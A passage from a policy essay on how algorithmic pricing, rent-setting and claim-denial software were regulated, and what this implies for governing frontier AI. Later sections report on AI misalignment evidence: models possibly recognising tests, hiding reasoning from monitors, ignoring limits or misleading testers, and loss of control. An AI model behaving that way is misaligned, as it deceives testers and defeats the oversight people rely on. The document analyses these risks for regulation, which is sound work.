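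- New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July that also froze the installation of new electronic shelf labels for a year. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) describes the ban as applying to businesses in general, but MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) limits it to groceries.
- Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill that would have been the strongest in the country. It also covered the use of personal data to set wages for workers such as Uber drivers.
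- California's bill passed both houses but missed a final vote on the last night of the session, as Novak (2026), in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*, reported.
- New York's legislature passed a ban in June, and the governor has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. New York City's council approved its own ban in November.

Most of the argument was about discounts. Suppose a shop wants to charge $10 to customers who won't look elsewhere and $8 to those who might. It can set the price at $8 and add $2 for the first group, or set it at $10 and send the second group a $2 coupon. Everyone pays the same either way, but the surcharge sounds like a punishment and the coupon like a favour. Polis objected that Colorado's bill would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices", according to The Colorado Sun's *Polis vetoes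 three progressive bills* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had urged him to veto it, also argued that it was too broad.

New York's bill is meant to close this gap. A shop could reward members of a loyalty scheme for past purchases, but it could not offer a discount to a customer who hesitates over an item in her online cart. The bill also exempts insurers and lets banks check credit before they lend, according to WAMC's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). Legislators left credit scoring alone in fields that already had their own rules.

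The accuracy explanation fails for shop prices, because people object more strongly to a tool the better it predicts what a shopper will pay. The inherited-law explanation correctly predicts that opponents would need new statutes, but it can't explain why Maryland and New Jersey passed them and Colorado did not, since none of the three had a cost rule for shops.

Moral views explain the content of the bills well, because nearly all the bills try to separate surcharges from ordinary discounts. They explain less well how the bills fared. Hepner's organisation found that about 78% of Republicans, Democrats and independents supported new limits, yet only Democrats voted for Colorado's bill and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

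Retailers' influence shows in Maryland's exceptions and probably in the Colorado veto. But New York's legislature passed its ban despite hard lobbying by grocery stores, business groups and Instacart. The organised supporters did not get everything they wanted there either. The main grocery workers' union pushed hardest for a ban on electronic shelf labels, which the Assembly never put to a vote.

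### Rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents for millions of American apartments. According to the Justice Department's 2024 complaint, landlords gave RealPage information that competitors normally keep secret, such as the rents on signed leases and the number of empty apartments. The software combined this information with a landlord's own records to recommend a daily price for each apartment. RealPage replied that landlords could reject any recommendation and that the software sometimes recommended lower rents.

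Suppose two buildings each have 100 apartments and 90 tenants paying $2,000 a month, so each collects $180,000. If one owner cuts the rent to $1,900 and takes eight tenants from the other, she collects 98 × $1,900 = $186,200. Her rival then has to cut his rent too, and if both end up with 90 tenants at $1,900, each collects only $171,000. Competition has saved the tenants money. An adviser who knows how many apartments are empty in both buildings can tell both owners to hold out for $2,000 without the owners having to speak to each other.

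Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, so the dispute was about whether sharing confidential information with the same adviser and following its advice counts as an agreement. Tenants began suing in late 2022, after ProPublica reported on the software. In October 2025, 26 landlords and property managers agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager.

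RealPage settled with the Justice Department the following month without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. Its software may still recommend rents, but not by using competitors' current private data. The company may train its models on competitors' private data only if that data is at least a year old.

Courts have drawn a similar distinction in cases about hotels. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. In July 2026 another appeals court, in a case about Atlantic City casino hotels, wrote that algorithms let firms collude "in ways that were inconceivable in 1890", when Congress passed the main antitrust statute.

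The legal explanation fits rent-setting software best. An old prohibition applied to a new tool, and the settlement removed the part that resembled a cartel while leaving the forecasting in place. But some legislators didn't think the old law was enough. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis restricted the software, and in October 2025 New York became the first state to do so. Enforcing a rule against a type of software is much easier than proving an agreement between companies that never spoke to one another.

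Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025. A Biden administration study had estimated that the software cost Denver renters more than $1,600 a year, according to Miami Herald's *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes ‘surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats* (2026). The fairness explanation correctly predicts the city bans but not the veto. The accuracy explanation fails again, since critics complained that the software was too good at raising rents.

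Landlords should have beaten scattered tenants easily, and business did get its way in Colorado, but this prediction doesn't account for class actions. A renter who loses $1,600 a year is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but American antitrust law triples damages and lets lawyers sue on behalf of a whole group for a share of the money. If 10,000 renters each lost $1,600, their claims would be worth $16 million, or $48 million after tripling. The law therefore created a well-funded opponent for the landlords without any tenant having to organise one.

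### Software that refuses health claims

A UnitedHealth subsidiary developed nH Predict, a tool that compares elderly patients with past patients to estimate how long they will need nursing care. Families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged that the company stopped paying when the estimated time ran out, regardless of what the patients' doctors advised. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

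The families also alleged that the tool was wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. That figure is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy because, by the families' own estimate, only about two policyholders in a thousand appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, 20 might lead to appeals and 18 to reversals, and nobody would know whether the other 9,980 were right. People with the strongest cases are also probably more likely to appeal.

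In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides state law on coverage. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, since its policy documents said doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. So the families could continue their case without proving the tool made bad forecasts.

However, human involvement can mean very little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the software only checked routine claims against lists of approved procedures. Patients sued Cigna too.

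California law had long required a clinician to make any refusal of care based on medical need. A law in force since January 2025 adds that software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds, and may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. Eric Loomis had made a similar complaint about group data in Wisconsin and lost. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

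Texas went a little further in 2025 and forbade reviewers to use automated systems, even in part, to make an "adverse determination", a finding that care is not medically necessary or appropriate. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) reminded insurers of this rule in June, along with nine other chapters of the state's insurance code that apply when they use AI. Most of these chapters cover insurance generally. One, for example, allows only licensed adjusters to investigate claims, so a company can't avoid the licensing rule by giving the work to software.

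Under the bulletin, existing standards require at a minimum that a decision made with AI not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The department expects a person to review and agree with any consequential decision made with AI before the company acts on it. The department can ask for an insurer's procedures but sets no minimum review time, so a process much like the one ProPublica described at Cigna could formally comply.

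The outcome closely matches the legal prediction. Insurers can still use software to sort claims and gather information, but only clinicians may refuse care. New statutes extended this existing requirement and made it clearer and stricter. Accuracy mattered more for health claims than for prices, because wrongful refusals started the dispute and the Texas standard forbids inaccurate decisions. Even a perfectly accurate tool would still break Texas's rule if it refused care.

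The other two explanations also fit this case fairly well. A patient who is refused care because of how other patients recovered has done nothing to deserve the refusal, and the California law addresses that directly. Doctors had a professional reason to keep control of the decision, as well as concern for their patients, and they had an association to lobby for them. Because both explanations predict the same result, this case can't show which mattered more.

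### How the predictions did

| | Shop prices | Rents | Health claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited law | Partly right | Mostly right | Right |
| Predictive accuracy | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Fairness and blame | Partly right | Partly right | Mostly right |
| Organised interests | Partly right | Partly right | Mostly right |

The marks are judgments, and a harsher marker could call several of the "partly right" entries wrong. The clearest result is that accuracy fails as an explanation in these cases, which limits what we can learn from the credit score dispute. Accuracy helped credit scores because insurance law calls for a forecast of losses. Nobody asks a shop to forecast how much a customer can bear to pay, so accuracy doesn't help the shop with regulators.

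None of the explanations predicted that one governor would veto both of Colorado's bills. Polis's office had warned that the 2026 bill might "interfere with the free functioning of markets", and he had vetoed a series of bills that technology companies and other businesses disliked. His term is ending. If the legislature passes the 2026 bill again and his successor signs it, Polis's own views will probably explain the earlier defeat better than business lobbying, which is unlikely to have weakened so quickly.

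Governor Kathy Hochul has yet to decide whether to sign New York's ban on surveillance pricing, so her decision can test the explanations. If organised interests determine the outcome, she will veto the bill or insist on broader exemptions for discounts, as the technology industry's Chamber of Progress has asked, according to PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. If ideas of fairness determine it, she will sign the bill largely as it stands. The explanations based on inherited law and accuracy give no reason to expect either outcome.

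## What carries over to governing frontier AI

New York's surveillance pricing bill would restrict one use of software, as the rules on credit scores and rents did. But a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can draft a letter, price a sofa or search a hospital's network for weaknesses. When a company uses one to set premiums or refuse claims, the four explanations should apply about as well as they do to older software.

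They fit less well when the risk comes from the model itself. One such risk is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon or to attack a power grid. Another is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Neither has yet caused a catastrophe, so regulators have no losses or victims' accounts to study.

### How far existing law reaches

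Existing laws can apply to new software and sometimes to the company that makes it. In 2022 federal prosecutors sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act because its algorithms disproportionately showed adverts for homes in mainly Black ZIP codes to Black Facebook users. Meta settled and agreed to run a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the adverts, as *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts. In 2024 a federal judge held that Workday, which sells hiring software, could be liable under employment discrimination law as an agent of the employers that use the software.

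Product liability and consumer protection law also apply to AI companies. A draft federal AI law of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden, for three years, state rules on developing frontier models but left those general laws in place, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Lawsuits are a weak defence against catastrophe because they mostly come after the harm. Kaminski (2023) adds in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI harms often fall on society as a whole, that their causes are hard to trace, and that some are still only risks when someone wants to sue.

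Liability also gives a developer too little incentive to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. Suppose releasing a model carries a one in a thousand chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Society would gain from a $500 million safeguard that removed the risk. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so its own expected loss is only $100 million and it does better without the safeguard.

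American insurance commissioners could stop price optimization with a bulletin because an old standard already tied rates to costs. Frontier AI regulators have no earlier standard to apply when deciding how dangerous a model may be.

### Laws on developers

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws on frontier safety by August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that also wants federal rules. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties.

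| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| Main duty | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Developers test their models, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
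| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

California defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers must explain how they will assess and reduce such risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies published safety frameworks as the main point of agreement among recent frontier AI laws.

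The state laws let officials punish a developer for breaking its own promises, but they don't limit how much risk it may take. An equivalent insurance law would make insurers file their rates and stick to them without barring excessive or unfairly discriminatory rates. Enforceable promises are still useful. The families who sued UnitedHealth were able to continue their case because the company had written in its own documents that clinical staff would make coverage decisions.

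### Approval without a statute

The federal government began approving AI model releases in 2026, although Congress had passed no law directing it to. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking computer systems. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both.

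OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration agreed in July. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August but did not publish it. This account comes from Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly warns of abuse, since a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a rival release a similar one.

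Like the Houston teachers, a developer in this position cannot check the reasoning behind the verdict. It also has less legal protection than the insurers who defeated Mike Kreidler's credit score ban in Washington, because no statute gives it a right to release a model and export control law gives officials wide discretion.

In addition to this informal approval, the administration made an agreement with six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Duball reported in September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the agreement relies on independent audits and internal controls. In December the two sides set deadlines for four goals of the agreement, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors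 to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and to set control standards and hold board reviews in January. The developers will choose their own auditors, much as insurers paid for some of the early research on credit scores.

### Three bills and the insurance comparison

Members of Congress have been trying to write a statute since at least 2025, when senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make federal testing a condition of sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In July 2026 representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the frontier safety part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined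 the new version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two proposals from the end of the year. None of the three is law. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
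| Who tests the models | Independent private verifiers | Independent private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard a model must meet | No binding federal standard | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release |

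The MONITOR Act is closest to prior approval of insurance rates, because the developer must wait for consent. An earlier version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill put more of the burden on government. A state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a private verifier found too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill.

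The choice of approval rule matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers finish ten models in a year and the agency can examine six. Under strict prior approval, four models wait. If officials have to go to court to stop a model, those four go on sale unexamined. The same happens if a missed deadline counts as consent, as it does for insurance rates in some states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised one proposed pre-release test on these grounds, writing that it "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the federal office that tests AI models. Its budget is $15 million a year, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls too small for systematic testing. The June draft would have raised it to $100 million, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

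Insurance is also a misleading guide to when approval should come. An insurance rate does no harm before it takes effect, but a developer's staff use a model for months before customers do, and it could escape their control during that time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates some kinds of catastrophic harm as more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use. Approval required only before public release would come too late to prevent harm from internal use. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would have government evaluators test models before developers deploy them internally.

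### What the evidence can show

An insurer seeking approval can submit claims data for regulators to test. Texas, for example, checked credit scores against claims data covering almost two million vehicle years. For catastrophes from frontier AI, the closest equivalent is a list of models that have not caused a catastrophe.

Suppose developers have released 30 comparable models without a disaster. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance of a clean record would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a risk that high is unlikely. At a 5% risk, the chance of a clean record is 21%, and at 1% it is 74%. Developers therefore can't tell a 1% risk from no risk using this record, and few people would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe with every new model. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below one in a thousand, developers would need about 3,000 clean releases. Even then,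 the record might not apply to the next model, because each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

Developers therefore have to argue from tests and from how they trained and monitored a model. Anthropic's August 2026 report argues this way for eight claims about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Two of the claims are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and that one kind of catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company thinks.

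METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and unpublished examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

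A regulator can take at most temporary reassurance from that reasoning. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor needs a new argument. METR also relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

In November METR published a second review on better terms. Anthropic shared extensive private data and could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended on anything redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's access depended on an agreement with the company under review, whereas Texas settled a dispute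 about prediction from credit scores because the regulator could demand insurers' data and run its own tests.

Some of the methods behind such reviews are also getting weaker. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than it expected (technical results in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) notes that one incident occurred during the institute's own testing.

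Incidents like that may be the most useful data regulators will get. Insurers charge drivers more for hard braking because it predicts crashes, even if the driver hasn't had one. An agency with several years of reports on models that ignored limits or misled their testers could look for the same kind of pattern. The incident reports California now requires could start such a record if the definition of an incident is broad enough to include near misses.

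### Voters and companies

Polls suggest the public would support strict rules. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hashim and colleagues also report that voters in a poll by their own publication want the next president to back a slowdown.

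In Oregon's vote on credit scores, support for a ban collapsed once voters heard that it might raise their own bills. None of these AI questions mentioned a downside, so their results should be read with caution. Pollsters could tell half their sample that a slowdown might delay new medicines or let China catch up, then compare support between the two halves. A large drop would mean that current support is a poor guide to how people would vote after an expensive campaign.

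Unusually, several developers are asking for regulation. ARI lists federal blueprints from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that he is glad the biggest companies are "clamoring for regulation".

Developers may be worried about their own technology, or they may want a single federal law in place of stricter state ones, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. The text of a final bill would help to distinguish the two motives. If a clause overriding state law returns late in the negotiations, the explanation based on organised interests will look stronger.

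So far the companies have not won on that point. The June draft, which did override state law, drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The current bills leave stronger state laws in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto a bill. He still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

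### Settle the burden of proof early

Missing evidence hurt NOW in Pennsylvania, the government in the Dutch SyRI case and the prison service in Canada, because each had to prove something it couldn't. Evidence about catastrophic risk will be missing for years, so whoever carries the burden of proof will probably lose most disputes. Legislators can still assign that burden before anyone knows which company will lose.

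Nearly every model will go on sale if regulators must prove that a model is dangerous, but few will if developers must prove that a model is safe. The second rule would in effect be a ban that legislators never voted for. A workable rule could split the burden between them. The developer would have to complete specified tests, give evaluators full access and answer their objections in writing. The regulator would have to publish its reasons for a refusal, and a court could review them. This would also address the main complaint about the current secret approvals.

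Critics reply that nobody knows what good proof looks like yet, so a statute could lock in the wrong test for decades. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Insurance law may offer a way around this. Its rule that rates may not be unfairly discriminatory has lasted for more than a century, while the methods of checking them have changed completely. A statute can set out who must prove what and leave the methods to an agency, but this works only if the agency has enough staff to keep them current.

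### Ban uses with plain victims

According to the European Commission, an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added it to the AI Act through an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. They tightened the law on one use with obvious victims while delaying general duties that companies found burdensome.

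The fairness explanation would predict this. The person in the picture did nothing to deserve it, and the harm is obvious without a statistical study. Better accuracy makes the harm worse, so developers can't answer the objection by improving the product. A narrow ban is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can tell what the app is for. Banning such a use doesn't require agreement on how risky AI is in general.

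Narrow bans on uses don't address the largest risks. Using a model to build a biological weapon is already a crime, and another ban won't deter the people who would try it. A general-purpose model that refuses to produce a nude image may still help an attacker in other ways. Legislators could also treat a narrow ban as proof that they have dealt with AI. Bans on uses work best as an addition to rules on developers, because each covers people the other doesn't.

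### Write conditions that someone can measure

Officials can enforce a condition only if they can tell when a company has broken it. For example, Texas's requirement that a person review consequential insurance decisions made with AI is hard to check. Virginia's accuracy condition for facial recognition was easy to check but covered the wrong kind of error.

Frontier AI laws have the same difficulty. Their thresholds mostly count the computing operations used in training. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the July version of the FRONTIER Act set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. A developer knows its total before training ends, so disputes should be rare. But the total is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing.

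Conditions tied directly to danger are harder to write. METR and Anthropic could plausibly disagree about whether the same models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, as police chiefs did when they adjusted the match threshold for face searches, but outsiders can't rely on a limit the company can change by itself.

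A deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' training may just teach models to do well on the tests. An auditor who checks compliance with a weak test could give false comfort. For now, the safer conditions are probably those about conduct, such as whether evaluators got access within a set number of days, whether the company reported an incident on time, and whether it released a model before the tests were complete. These don't show that a model is safe, but a court can decide whether a company met them.

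*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Regulators could apply this by requiring developers to show that monitors still catch planted problems at some minimum rate, and by withdrawing permission to deploy a model when the rate falls below it. The AI Security Institute's findings suggest that some developers would soon fail this requirement.

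### Act early, and expect reversals

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition did not disrupt police work because the city's police were not using the software. Credit scores were much harder to remove from car insurance pricing once millions of drivers had discounts based on them. A regulator who wants to restrict a model should therefore act before hospitals, banks and programmers depend on it. The Commerce Department restricted Fable only three days after Anthropic launched it for general use. The same order a year later would have interrupted far more people's work and faced far more opposition.

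Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months. This delay is risky because companies might by then depend on models that would not meet the bill's standards, and they would ask for extra time, like the agencies in Washington State's algorithm bill.

Regulating early also means regulating on the weakest evidence, which makes mistakes more likely. New Orleans restricted facial recognition before homicides rose, then allowed it again on narrower terms. Federal AI policy has already changed direction more than once. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, promised to avoid licensing, and then began holding back models within ten days of repeating the promise. Legislators could plan for such changes by requiring a review every two years and stating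 in advance what evidence would justify loosening or tightening a rule.

A scheduled review gives companies a date to lobby towards, though, and a rule that everyone expects to lapse may not change anyone's investment plans. The bigger objection is that a city can lift a ban that proves too strict, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that follows from a rule that was too lax. This favours starting with stricter rules for the most dangerous capabilities and loosening them later, although it doesn't justify strict rules for every chatbot.

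### Is existing law enough?

Judge Frank Easterbrook argued in the 1990s that the internet needed no more special law than the horse did, because general principles of contract, property and tort could govern it. The argument carries over to AI quite well. Old rules stopped price optimization in insurance and the most cartel-like part of rent-setting software, and courts developed those rules over decades of disputes. A new agency might write worse ones, and a licensing system could protect the few companies that can afford the paperwork. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied to Easterbrook that studying a new technology can expose gaps in the old law.

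Catastrophic risk looks like a gap in existing law. One fix within that law would be to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that victims could collect more than the company is worth. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the models. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They would probably exclude the worst cases or cap what they pay, and the government would bear the rest. If insurers started selling large amounts of catastrophe cover at a modest price, the case for relying on existing law would be much stronger.

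### Would only a ban or a pause do?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Cotra says a growing number of researchers and industry leaders want to slow development soon, though many do not call for a permanent ban.

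The best argument for a ban is that regulators who choose an alternative assume people will build the technology. Kaminski argues that risk regulators in general try to make a technology safer and seldom ask whether anyone should use it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did much the same when it attached warnings to COMPAS and left it in use. If METR can't rule out misalignment in today's models, a regulator with similar methods will not be able to approve much more capable ones with any confidence. On this view, allowing development under conditions would give a dangerous project official approval.

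A ban has to define what it forbids, and that is hard for a capability nobody has seen. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill's list of precursor traits would criminalise existing AI. A narrower list might miss the danger, as when Michigan banned lenders' credit scores in car insurance but not insurers' own scores. A national ban also can't bind developers abroad, just as San Francisco's ban on police facial recognition could not bind the neighbouring forces that ran searches for its officers.

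The SAFE AI Act offers an option between a pause and ordinary regulation. The federal testing office could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The office would need a reliable way to measure growth in capabilities, and METR and Anthropic's disagreement over the early warning threshold suggests that it does not have one yet. The draft also allows limits on inputs, and limits on computing power would be easier to check.
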